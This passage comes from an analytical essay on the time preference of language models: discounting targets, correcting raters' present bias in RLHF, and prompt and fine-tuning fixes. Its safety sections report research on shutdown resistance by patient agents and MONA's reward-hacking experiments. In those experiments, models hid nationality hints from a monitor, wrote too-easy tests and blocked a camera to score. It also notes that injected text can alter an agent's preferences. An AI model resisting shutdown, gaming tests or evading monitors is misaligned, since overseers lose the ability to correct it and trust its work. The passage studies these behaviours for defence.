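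Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different bodies of text but rejected the idea as "costly and unrealistic", which is true for a commercial model. A small model is affordable to pretrain, but it may not understand the questions, and the experiment would then produce more scores near zero.

The nearest published result is about risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk, and that further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. This shows that post-training data can set an economic preference, but it doesn't show where the original aversion came from. An affordable compromise for time preference would be to continue pretraining an existing open model on the three versions of the text. The model would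 already have learned from millions of people's decisions, so a small effect would be hard to interpret, but a large one would show that text alone can change how a model chooses between now and later.

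## Which time preference a model should have

A developer who wants to correct a model's time preference needs to decide how much the model should discount future rewards. Removing all discounting would be a mistake, because there is often good reason to take a smaller reward now instead of a larger one later.

### When discounting is justified

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reduce the decision to a comparison between how fast the reward grows while the chooser waits and how fast delay lowers its value to the chooser. The chooser should wait while the first rate is higher, and take the reward when the two become equal. Suppose a reward starts at nothing and grows by $1,000 every year, and the chooser discounts at 5 per cent a year. After ten years the reward is growing at 10 per cent a year, so the chooser should wait. After 20 years it is growing at 5 per cent, so the chooser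 should take it, even though the chooser's preferences have not changed.

Interest, inflation and the risk that a reward never arrives all justify some discounting. Uncertainty about the size of the reward also matters to a cautious chooser. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, it lowers the effective growth rate to

g − ησ²/2

where g is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility and η measures the chooser's aversion to risk. An investment with average growth of 6 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent is then worth no more to someone with an η of 2 than a certain 2 per cent.

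Urgent need can justify far steeper discounting. Suppose two people each need $1,000 a month to survive, and neither cares less about the future simply because it is later. One spends $3,000 a month and the other $1,100. With η at 1, the model implies that increasing spending by 2 per cent a year is worthwhile for the first person if savings return 3 per cent. The second person needs a return of 22 per cent, because even a small cut in spending now would bring them much closer to the minimum they need to survive. The second person would score as very impatient on a discounting test.

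As Tannira and Bettencourt point out, slow growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as steep discounting. A developer therefore can't tell from a high k whether there is anything to correct.

### When a reversal is a mistake

Even a preference reversal can be sensible. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries will probably ripen first, but the blackberries have more calories. Either crop may ripen early, and crows may eat it before the blackbird does.

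Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and due on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 150 and due on day 20. Each crop has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any day before it is due, and crows arrive at a rate of about 10 per cent a day. The table shows the expected value of each bush under Dasgupta and Maskin's formula.

| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 56 |
| 9, if neither crop has ripened or gone | 91 | 78 |

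The bird should start at the blackberry bush and switch before day 9, even though its tastes and the danger from crows haven't changed. Part of the blackberries' appeal was that they might ripen early. That chance shrinks with each day they don't ripen, which lowers the value of the larger reward more. Uncertainty about when a reward will come therefore has a different effect from uncertainty about whether it will come at all. The second kind makes a chooser more willing to wait as time passes without a failure.

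The same switch is a mistake if both dates are fixed. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved urges suited to uncertain dates, and that these urges mislead them when the dates are certain. They cite experiments in which pigeons chose between a small, early portion of food and a large, late one, and could change their choice later. Many that chose the large portion switched to the small one. After many rounds, a large fraction of the frequent switchers learned to peck a key that removed the option to switch.

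This suggests a criterion for error that doesn't depend on a developer's views about patience. If a chooser who understands the situation would want to remove the option to switch, then switching is a mistake by the chooser's own standards. The blackbird would gain nothing by committing itself to the blackberry bush. Discounting tests give exact dates, so uncertain timing can't justify a model's reversal between $100 and $110 unless the model has reason to doubt those dates.

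Other errors come from misjudging the options. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* finds that people who are unsure which option is best treat different delays somewhat alike, so they look very impatient over short delays and less impatient over long ones. Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) suggest that declining discount rates may come from a distorted sense of probability. In that case, people are right to allow for risk but misjudge how much to allow. An assistant could help with both problems by doing the calculation, without trying to change what the person wants.

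### Four targets for a pension decision

Suppose a healthy 58-year-old asks an assistant whether to cash in a pension early. The user can have $60,000 now or $100,000 at 67, both after tax and in today's money, but the pension pays nothing if the user dies before 67. The user has a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.97 per year, and safe savings earn 4 per cent a year after inflation. A second user has the same pension and preferences but is ill, with a 50 per cent chance of living to 67.

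The table shows what the later payment is worth today under four possible targets. The model should recommend waiting if that value is above $60,000. For simplicity, we assume the healthy user is certain to reach 67.

| Target | Healthy user | Ill user |
|---|---|---|
| The user's present choice | $57,000 | $28,500 |
| The choice the user would endorse on reflection | $76,000 | $38,000 |
| A market interest rate | $70,300 | $70,300 |
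| No discounting of welfare for time alone | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Following the healthy user's present choice means recommending the $60,000. This respects the user's right to decide about their own money, but the recommendation depends on when they ask, because a year earlier the same person would have planned to wait. The recommendation is also poor advice for someone who wants help deciding, since it only repeats what they are already inclined to do.

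On reflection, a user would choose without the present bias, β, but with the same steady impatience, δ. Nobody can observe this choice directly, so a developer may be tempted to assume that every user would agree with them on reflection. The assistant can get some evidence by asking whether, a year ago, the user would have wanted to block early withdrawals. A healthy user who says yes probably has a present bias, but a user who is ill has a good reason to say no.

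A market rate is easy to check and the same for everyone, but it gives the ill user bad advice because it ignores the chance of dying. Ordinary mortality matters less. Tannira and Bettencourt cite death rates of roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent a year at age 65. Applying these rates to all nine years reduces the $70,300 to between $60,800 and $64,200, so waiting is still better, but only slightly at the higher rate. The right market rate also depends on the user. For someone who would otherwise carry credit card debt at 20 per cent, $100,000 in nine years is worth only about $19,400 today.

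The last target counts a year of the user's welfare equally whenever it occurs. It still allows for the risk of death, and it doesn't treat a dollar as equally useful at every age. The $100,000 in the table assumes that a dollar does the user as much good at 67 as at 58. A user who is about to lose their home may be better off taking the money now, even if future welfare isn't discounted. Likewise, economists who give future welfare full weight can still discount future spending. If spending grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1.5, the formula in *Why wait?* gives a discount rate of 3 per cent, because an extra dollar helps richer people less.

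If the early payment were $80,000 instead of $60,000, the healthy user should take it under every target except the last. Overriding mild impatience that the user would stand by is hard to justify when only the user loses money by it. But if a company asks whether to bury waste that will harm its neighbours in 30 years, the company's impatience is no reason to give that harm less weight.

For personal advice, the best target therefore seems to be the choice the person would make on reflection, with the assistant supplying the facts about interest rates and survival chances. The case for giving welfare equal weight at all dates is much stronger when the decision could harm other people.

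### Whether developers may overrule raters

If raters prefer answers that help users cash in their pensions, a developer who wants the model to favor what users would choose on reflection will have to overrule some of the raters. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether the developer has the right to do this depends on the role the raters play.

Raters who are an *extension* of the designers should answer as the designers would, so the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT in this category because its developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Raters may instead provide *evidence*, for example about whether an answer is true or what the public finds offensive. A representative group of raters may also have *authority*, if the developer agrees to be bound by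 them. The developer then has a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks the decision is wrong.

Coyne doesn't discuss time preference, but the distinction affects whether a developer should correct for raters' present bias. If the raters provide evidence about whether early withdrawal leaves users worse off, the correction removes a systematic error. If they provide evidence about what the public prefers, their impatience is part of what the developer wanted to measure, and removing it makes the result less accurate. If they have the authority to decide, the correction overturns a decision that the developer promised to respect.

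Coyne warns that treating raters as an extension of the designers risks elitism and paternalism, because it lets a few people decide for everyone else. This objection is especially strong for time preference, because well-paid developers may mistake urgent need for bias. A person close to subsistence can make a sensible choice that looks extremely impatient.

One reply is that deferring to raters doesn't leave the decision to the user either. Raters are strangers who won't live on the pension, and training on their judgments gives every user the raters' time preference. A developer who corrects only what users would reject on reflection is arguably less paternalistic than one who passes on the raters' bias. This defence works only if the developer has asked users, including poor ones, what they would reject. Coyne also gives reasons for designers to keep some control, including that someone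 must remain accountable for the harm a model does.

Coyne recommends dividing the raters' work into questions and choosing the appropriate role for raters in each. In the pension case, a developer could ask financial experts what usually happens to people who withdraw early, and train the assistant to leave the trade-off between now and later to the user. A representative panel could decide whether the assistant should ever refuse to help with a withdrawal. The developer should also disclose whether it corrected the ratings and how. Coyne warns that developers who claim to defer to raters but keep control can appear to shift responsibility that is still theirs.

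### Safety arguments about the horizon

A short-sighted model can do harm by neglecting later consequences. An agent that maintains a company's software might skip backups because any failure would come months later. But a model that gives a lot of weight to distant outcomes has more reason to pursue long-term plans of its own, including plans to avoid being shut down.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calculates this for an agent that earns one unit of reward per step and has a probability p of being shut down at each step. The agent can resist once and remove the risk for good. If its discount factor is γ per step, the most it should be willing to pay for this is

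C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the formula gives these values:

| Discount factor γ | Highest cost worth paying, in steps of reward |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 |

An agent with a γ below about 0.76 wouldn't resist even if there were no added penalty, because resisting means giving up the current step's reward.

The calculation assumes that the agent wants to keep earning reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by Thornley that doesn't assume this. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent shutdown, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will reliably cause it. Patience can make the outcome matter more to the agent, but the agent's values determine whether it prevents or causes shutdown. Turner and colleagues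 argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that showing how an agent would act under most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

Human-like discounting would be a poor compromise, because a hyperbolic curve can combine both dangers.

A better approach is to separate two horizons: how far ahead the model looks when it judges what will help the user, and how far into the future training teaches it to pursue rewards. An assistant can warn a user about poverty at 80 even if none of its rewards depend on what happens then.

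### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that separates these horizons. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action that maximises its reward now, r₀, plus its discounted later rewards. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an approval score, a₀, for the current action:

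r₀ + a₀

The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. In the pension case, the overseer might approve an answer that explains the cost of early withdrawal because they expect it to help the user in nine years. The model receives the whole reward immediately, so training gives it no incentive to set up a higher reward for itself in a later conversation.

The method targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a model takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary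 reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, although both versions received the same rewards for each step.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured reward was high even though its programs did badly on better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

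The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of a model made from the rewritten text, the hidden hints about nationality returned. They therefore want the overseer to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing its results. This conflicts with the hindsight simulation that Liang and colleagues tested, in which raters see a simulated outcome before judging. Hindsight helps when an assistant can fool a rater within a single answer, which MONA doesn't prevent. But it also rewards any strategy whose outcome looks good, even one the overseer doesn't understand.

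A model trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to need it. They intend it for much more capable systems, whose reward hacking people may be unable to detect.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a third experiment, in which an agent in a simple grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases, while an agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with scores from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best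 version still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. The lack of cheating is also little evidence that the method is safe, because the agent rarely completed the task.

No one seems to have tested whether MONA changes a model's choices between earlier and later payments. The method would make the overseer's time preference more important. If the overseer gives later benefits half their proper weight, the approval scores will too, and the model won't learn from later rewards that could correct them.

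## Correcting for raters' present bias during training

A developer who knows that raters give later benefits half their proper weight can try to infer what the raters value from their choices. This requires a model of the bias, and the result can only be as good as that model. The developer could instead change when or how raters choose, or give less influence to ratings that seem biased.

### Inferring preferences from hyperbolic choices

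*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what people like from the routes they take to lunch. Most such programs assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips, so they would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit simply values smoking. Evans and colleagues' program also allows for hyperbolic discounting.

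In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, but her route passes a donut shop and she goes in. Suppose donuts bring her 10 units of pleasure on arrival and 4 units of discomfort one step later. The café is two steps past the donut shop and brings her 2 units of pleasure on arrival and 10 one step later. Alice discounts hyperbolically with a discount rate (k) of 1 per step, so she divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps until she receives it.

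| Alice's position | Value of the donuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps before the donut shop | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| At the donut shop | 8 | 3.17 |

Alice is *naive*, so she plans as if she will still prefer the café when she reaches the donut shop. Beth has the same tastes and discounting, but she is *sophisticated*. She foresees that she would give in, so she takes a detour around the shop. If the detour is two steps longer, the café is still worth 0.87 to her when she sets out, so it remains the better plan.

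Both routes contain clues about the bias. If Alice had only wanted donuts, she would have gone to a second donut shop closer to the starting point. The program compares many imaginary walkers who differ in their tastes, discount rates, foresight and randomness, and gives more weight to those most likely to take the observed route. It infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

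In another test, a walker ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, it would have inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as a mistake. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent (margin of error 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, which is barely a majority and lends the program little support.

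When people didn't know what the walker knew, they explained the routes more often by ordinary tastes or false beliefs than by temptation. Alice might not have known that the closer donut shop was open, for example. A rater who picks one of two responses leaves far fewer clues than someone walking across a town.

### One choice, several explanations

Response A, the finished solution to the student's exercise, was worth 6 now and 2 later, and response B, the explanation, was worth 3 now and 7 later. A rater who halves later value makes the same choices as an unbiased rater who thinks the later benefits are half as large.

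| Rater | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Halves later values of 2 and 7 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 |
| Counts later values of 1 and 3.5 in full | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 |

Both raters pick A 62 per cent of the time, however often the developer asks. If the developer assumes a bias and doubles the later values, B correctly comes out ahead for the first rater but wrongly comes out ahead for the second, whose preference for A was sound.

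*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which contains what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who always picks A may want A and choose perfectly, want to avoid A and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and pick A out of habit.

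More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict the person's every action. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because absurd explanations like these are among the simplest, while a realistic account of human values and biases is complicated. This part of the argument is less formal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it.

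Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer has to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as an error, because nobody can derive these from behaviour alone. Evans and colleagues did this when they assumed that their walkers had stable tastes and a hyperbolic discount curve. Such assumptions needn't be arbitrary. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

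*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even when we know someone discounts hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their values to determine the best course of action for them.

A rater's discounting may also change from hour to hour. According to Gabaix and Laibson, people discount the future more when they can't think carefully about a choice between now and later, for instance because they're distracted. A β that a developer measures at the start of a shift may therefore be wrong by the end of it. If the rater doesn't know about the exam at all, the developer needs something like hindsight simulation instead of a correction for bias.

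### Choosing in advance

A developer can avoid part of this problem by having people choose before either benefit is immediate. Suppose the student decides on Monday what kind of help to get with Thursday's exercise. Everything now lies in the future, so a β of 0.5 halves all four values:

A = 0.5 × (6 + 2) = 4
B = 0.5 × (3 + 7) = 5

B now has the higher total, and the student picks A only 27 per cent of the time instead of 62. The developer doesn't need to know β to get the order right, because any β above zero reduces both totals by the same proportion. Read and van Leeuwen's experiment is good evidence that choosing in advance matters when the rewards are people's own. Participants chose far fewer unhealthy snacks when choosing a week ahead than when choosing on the day.

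B's lead is still 1 when it should be 2. To correct it, the developer could estimate β from another pair of responses whose benefits are all immediate. If one of them leads by 2 when people choose on the day and by 1 when they choose in advance, β is 0.5, and dividing B's lead by 0.5 restores it to 2. However, the lead could also shrink because people take less care over a distant choice.

How far ahead people have to choose depends on the shape of their discounting. With the quasi-hyperbolic formula, any delay that stops the first benefit from counting as immediate is enough. A hyperbolic discounter needs a longer delay. Suppose the exam comes 30 days after the exercise and the student's k is 1/30 per day, which halves the value of a benefit 30 days away. A week ahead, the student still prefers A, by 5.76 to 5.57. The student values the two equally 15 days ahead and prefers B only when choosing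 earlier than that.

Choosing in advance can't correct impatience. If the student discounts exponentially and the 30 days before the exam halve its value, the student still prefers A no matter how early they decide.

The advance choice also isn't obviously the one to trust. Skalse and Abate describe a hyperbolic discounter who buys a gym membership to exercise but then prefers to go home. They note that there is no single right answer to which policy is best for this person. A developer who trusts the advance choice makes the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

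The assumption is fairly safe here, because the person learned nothing new between buying the membership and going home. But a student who decides on Monday might have a fever on Thursday, and it would then be sensible to want the finished solution. So developers should ask people who switch whether anything has changed. Raters also judge on behalf of strangers, so developers would have to check that moving the dates affects raters' choices too.

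### How accurate the model of the bias must be

Using raters' data with a wrong assumption about the raters can be worse than having no data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known values and biases, including three kinds of short-sightedness, and measured how well a program could infer the values from their behaviour. When the program modelled a biased person as rational apart from random noise, its estimate of that person's values was often worse than its initial guess.

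One example takes place on a small grid with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further away. A short-sighted person plans only a few steps ahead, so they don't consider the larger reward and head for the nearby one. A program that assumes the person is rational concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to them as the distant one.

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's, if the program learning from it has the right model of the bias. They simulated drivers who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preferences, so the program learned almost nothing about those preferences. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed overtook by going off the road. Their behaviour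 gave the program about half the information it needed to tell four possible sets of preferences apart.

Not every bias in ratings has that advantage. A rater who ignores the exam completely reveals nothing about how well either response prepares the student for it, so even a perfect model of the bias couldn't recover that information.

A model of the bias doesn't have to be exact to be useful to developers. In many of the simulations, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed people are rational apart from random errors. This was true even when the program mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

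The student's two responses show why. Suppose separate ratings find that A is better by 3 for the student's immediate needs. Suppose also that 62 per cent of raters prefer A overall, which corresponds to a lead of 0.5. Later consequences must then have reduced A's lead by 2.5. Dividing 2.5 by an assumed β gives B's later advantage before discounting.

| Assumed β | B's estimated later advantage | Estimated overall result |
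|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 2.5 | A leads by 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | B leads by 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | B leads by 2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | B leads by 7 |

If the true β is 0.5, any assumed β below about 0.83 ranks the responses correctly. But assuming 0.25 makes B's lead more than three times too large, and a reward model trained on such figures might neglect immediate needs in other cases. If the raters have no bias, the last three rows all rank the responses incorrectly.

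These were all simulations, mostly in very simple environments, and the researchers gave each simulated person one bias. Real raters have several biases at once, and nobody can look up their true values to check the result.

### Giving less weight to suspect ratings

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a judge to estimate how likely it is that a bias influenced each rating. They give suspect ratings less weight when training the reward model, rather than trying to reconstruct what raters value.

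The Bradley-Terry formula can include a weight w, which developers usually keep the same for every rating:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(w × (r_A − r_B))

Horter and colleagues instead calculate a separate w for each rating:

w = logistic(s × (θ − q))

Here q is the judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rating, θ (theta) is a threshold, and s determines how sharply the weight falls as q passes θ. The paper calls this weight β, but it is unrelated to the β of present bias. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, θ was 0.4 and s was 30, so a rating with a q of 0.3 had a weight of 0.95 and one with a q of 0.5 had a weight of 0.05.

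Suppose three ratings favour a biased answer and one favours a sound answer. With equal weights, the biased answer leads by about 1.1 in the reward model. Adjusting the weight of all four ratings together changes the size of this lead but not its direction. If the judge gives the biased ratings a q of 0.5 and the sound one a q of 0.3, the sound answer leads by about 2.6.

The larger experiment used the collection of tests by Malberg and colleagues. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias, and kept the other 29 biases, including hyperbolic discounting. They turned each test into a choice between the least and the most biased option. They generated the labels without human raters, usually with three favouring the most biased option for every one favouring the least biased.

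They trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and used its scores to train another copy of Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trained model chose the sound option on 2,900 test questions. Before any of this training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Sound labels to biased labels | Equal weights | Weights from the judge |
|---|---|---|
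| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal weights, the model almost always gave the biased answer once biased labels were in the majority, even though a quarter of the labels were sound. The judge's weights prevented this. The correction also helped a second model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before training to 60 per cent. The corrected Mistral model did about as well as the original on a general test of truthfulness.

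A smaller experiment tested whether it is enough to recognise questions that tend to provoke a bias. When Horter and colleagues based the weights only on the question, accuracy was 9.4 per cent, about the same as without correction. Weights based on the chosen response gave 54.6 per cent. Weighting by question alone also reduces the influence of raters who resisted the bias, whose ratings are the most useful. A developer therefore shouldn't discard every rating that involves a choice between now and later.

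The correction depends heavily on how accurately the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the correction raised the trained model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points compared with equal weights. For the four types that it recognised with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The method can therefore fail completely on a particular bias despite an average of 67.6 per cent, so the result for hyperbolic discounting is more useful than the average to a developer worried about present bias.

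Present bias may be especially hard to correct. A judge can recognise a faulty probability calculation from a single rating, but it can't tell from one rating whether a rater was present-biased, impatient or in urgent need. If the judge flagged every choice of an earlier benefit, it would train the model to favour waiting in general, which could make the model more patient than the raters would want even on reflection.

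A developer may also lack the labelled data that Horter and colleagues had. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its estimates for those. They chose θ and s using questions whose sound answers they knew. For real ratings of long responses, a developer would first have to decide which answers are sound, which again raises the problem of paternalism.

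Reducing the weight of ratings also works only if some raters choose the sound answer. If every rater prefers the finished solution, training still rewards it, only less strongly. Advance choice could reverse that result because it changes the ratings.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers can also try to influence how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. The vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these values and then compared short paths.

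People can judge such a path by what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call its *partial return* or its *regret*. Partial return is the sum of the points the vehicle earns along the path, so it favours a path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal. Regret reflects how good the vehicle's decisions were given everything that could follow, so it favours a path towards the goal. Because regret takes later consequences into account, moving people towards it resembles correcting short-sightedness.

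When the interface displayed one of these measures next to each path, people's choices moved towards it. But real raters can't have such a display, because nobody knows the true values in advance. The researchers therefore taught two groups of ten people to calculate and apply one of the measures. Both groups followed the measure they had learned significantly more closely than an untrained group did.

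The training didn't always carry over to a new game with different rules. People who had learned to add up points continued to do so, but those who had learned the far-sighted measure did no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the measure tired them, and these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to the far-sighted measure, which left less room for improvement.

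Changing only the question had smaller effects. In groups of nine, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards counting points, compared with asking which path they preferred. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move people significantly towards the far-sighted measure. In a version of the game with random events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did, although the researchers had written that question for a different purpose.

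These results show that training and wording can change ratings, but the experiments didn't test present bias, because participants received nothing tempting along the way and knew the value of every outcome. It was also easier to direct their attention to immediate results than to later ones, but a developer who wants more far-sighted ratings would need raters to focus on the later ones.

Raters' beliefs about their task may also matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people often change their ratings when they think they are teaching a system, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm they approve of. Telling raters that an assistant will learn from their choices might therefore make them more far-sighted, but it might also make them choose whatever sounds most responsible, whether or not it helps the student.

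Developers could also ask raters simpler questions. Enke reports that people's choices become more hyperbolic as the options become more complex, and that nearly the same pattern appears in tasks with similar calculations but no delay. If part of what looks like present bias comes from the difficulty of the comparison, splitting the comparison up could reduce it. Raters could judge which response helps the student more tonight and, separately, which one prepares the student better for the exam.

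A developer would then add the two results without discounting the second. A leads by 3 tonight and B leads by 5 for the exam, so B wins by 2. This works only if raters answer the second question as though the exam were that day. If they care half as much because the exam is far off, B's lead shrinks to 2.5 and A wins by 0.5, as it did with the single question.

A developer could find out which of these happens by having some raters compare preparation for an exam tomorrow and others compare the same preparation for an exam in a month. If B's lead is smaller in the second group, the split question hasn't removed the discounting.

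## Changing the time preference of a trained model

Better ratings come too late for a developer whose model is already trained, or who rents one from another company. That developer can still add instructions to the prompt or train the model a little further on chosen examples (*fine-tuning*). A developer with full control of the model can also change its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text.

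| Intervention | What the developer needs | How long the change lasts | Who can most easily undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The ability to send text | One conversation | Anyone whose text the model reads |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, or a training service run by their owner | Until someone trains the model again | Whoever can train the model |
| Changing activations | The weights and control of the running model | As long as the change is switched on | Whoever runs the model |

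### Prompts

Bini and colleagues, who found that three of the four largest models reversed their choice on the $100 or $110 question, also tried to correct the models. They began the prompt by telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which weights the usefulness of each outcome by its probability. Across twelve models and six questions about preferences, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points. A sentence casting the model as an ordinary retail investor lowered that share by 3.9 points.

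Only one of the six questions concerned time, and these figures pool all six. Rational answers to that question rose by about 26 points if it accounts for the whole gain, but the prompt had no effect on present bias if the gain came from the other questions. The instruction is also an odd choice for this purpose because expected utility is a rule about risk, and an investor can follow it while discounting at 5 or 500 per cent a year. At best, the instruction might stop a model from reversing its preferences, but it doesn't specify how impatient the model should be.

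The models also labelled their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical, and the rational-investor sentence raised the share of "analytical" labels by 11.4 percentage points. When Bini and colleagues controlled for these labels and for the models' stated confidence, the sentence's effect on rational answers almost vanished. They conclude that the sentence works through confidence and type of reasoning. But the models gave their choice first and the label last, so a model playing a rational investor may have labelled its choice as such an investor would.

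Bini and colleagues also tested longer corrections, but only on three questions about risk. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did no better than the single sentence. Adding a summary of the classic findings on human bias, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, cut rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload, but it seems at least as likely that the model imitated the biases described in the summary. The four-step procedure was also long and had no clear effect, and Yechiam and Tarabeih found that describing a bias to a model can be enough to produce it. Explaining hyperbolic discounting to a model and asking it to avoid the bias might therefore make the bias stronger.

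A more promising prompt would give the target as a number, such as a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, and specify whether payment is certain. The model can then calculate an answer, and the developer can check it. This works for pensions but gives little guidance on whether to postpone a software backup.

However a developer words a prompt that sets a model's time preference, other text in the prompt can undo it. The retail-investor and rational-investor sentences moved answers about equally far in opposite directions. The developer's instruction and everything that follows it reach the model as text, and the model's answer depends on all of it. Developers train models to give their instructions priority, but a user can still ask for the view of someone who puts the present first, and an agent may read a payday lender's web page halfway through a task.

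For personal advice, it is partly an advantage that users can change a model's time preference, because the right preference depends on the user, and a seriously ill user should be able to change it. In an agent that spends a company's money, it is a weakness, because people who want some of that money could send the agent messages that change its preference.

### Fine-tuning to a target

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new preference doesn't depend on an instruction staying in the conversation. Buchanan and Foster used it to give a model a chosen degree of risk aversion. Their method relies on the scores, called *logits*, that a model gives to every possible next token. If the model must answer with the single token A or B, and u is the logit, its relative preference is

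P(A rather than B) = logistic((u_A − u_B) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for raters. With people, a researcher has to infer the difference in value from many choices, but with an open model the researcher can read it directly.

Buchanan and Foster then assumed a utility function that depends on an investment's expected return and how widely that return varies, with one number for risk aversion. They set target values for that number and fine-tuned an open model on the resulting utilities. The model's choices closely matched the targets.

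They did not test time preference. Every option was an asset with an expected return and a standard deviation, and none had a delay, so it is unproven that the method would work as well for patience. Adapting it looks straightforward, at least on paper. A developer could train the model to choose the later payment with log odds of

s × (ln(later sum / sooner sum) − r × gap)

Here r is the target discount rate per year, the gap between the payments is in years, and s sets how decisive the model should be. With r at 0.05 and s at 20, the model should choose $110 in a year over $100 now about 71 per cent of the time, and $104 in a year over $100 now about 45 per cent of the time. The rule discounts exponentially, so a model that learned it exactly would have no present bias.

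It is harder to say whether the model would learn the rule or just the format of the questions. Buchanan and Foster found that, before any fine-tuning, moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, plainly worse asset could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. A discount rate trained into a model with two-option questions might not hold when a third option is added, let alone in a conversation about whether to retrain as a nurse.

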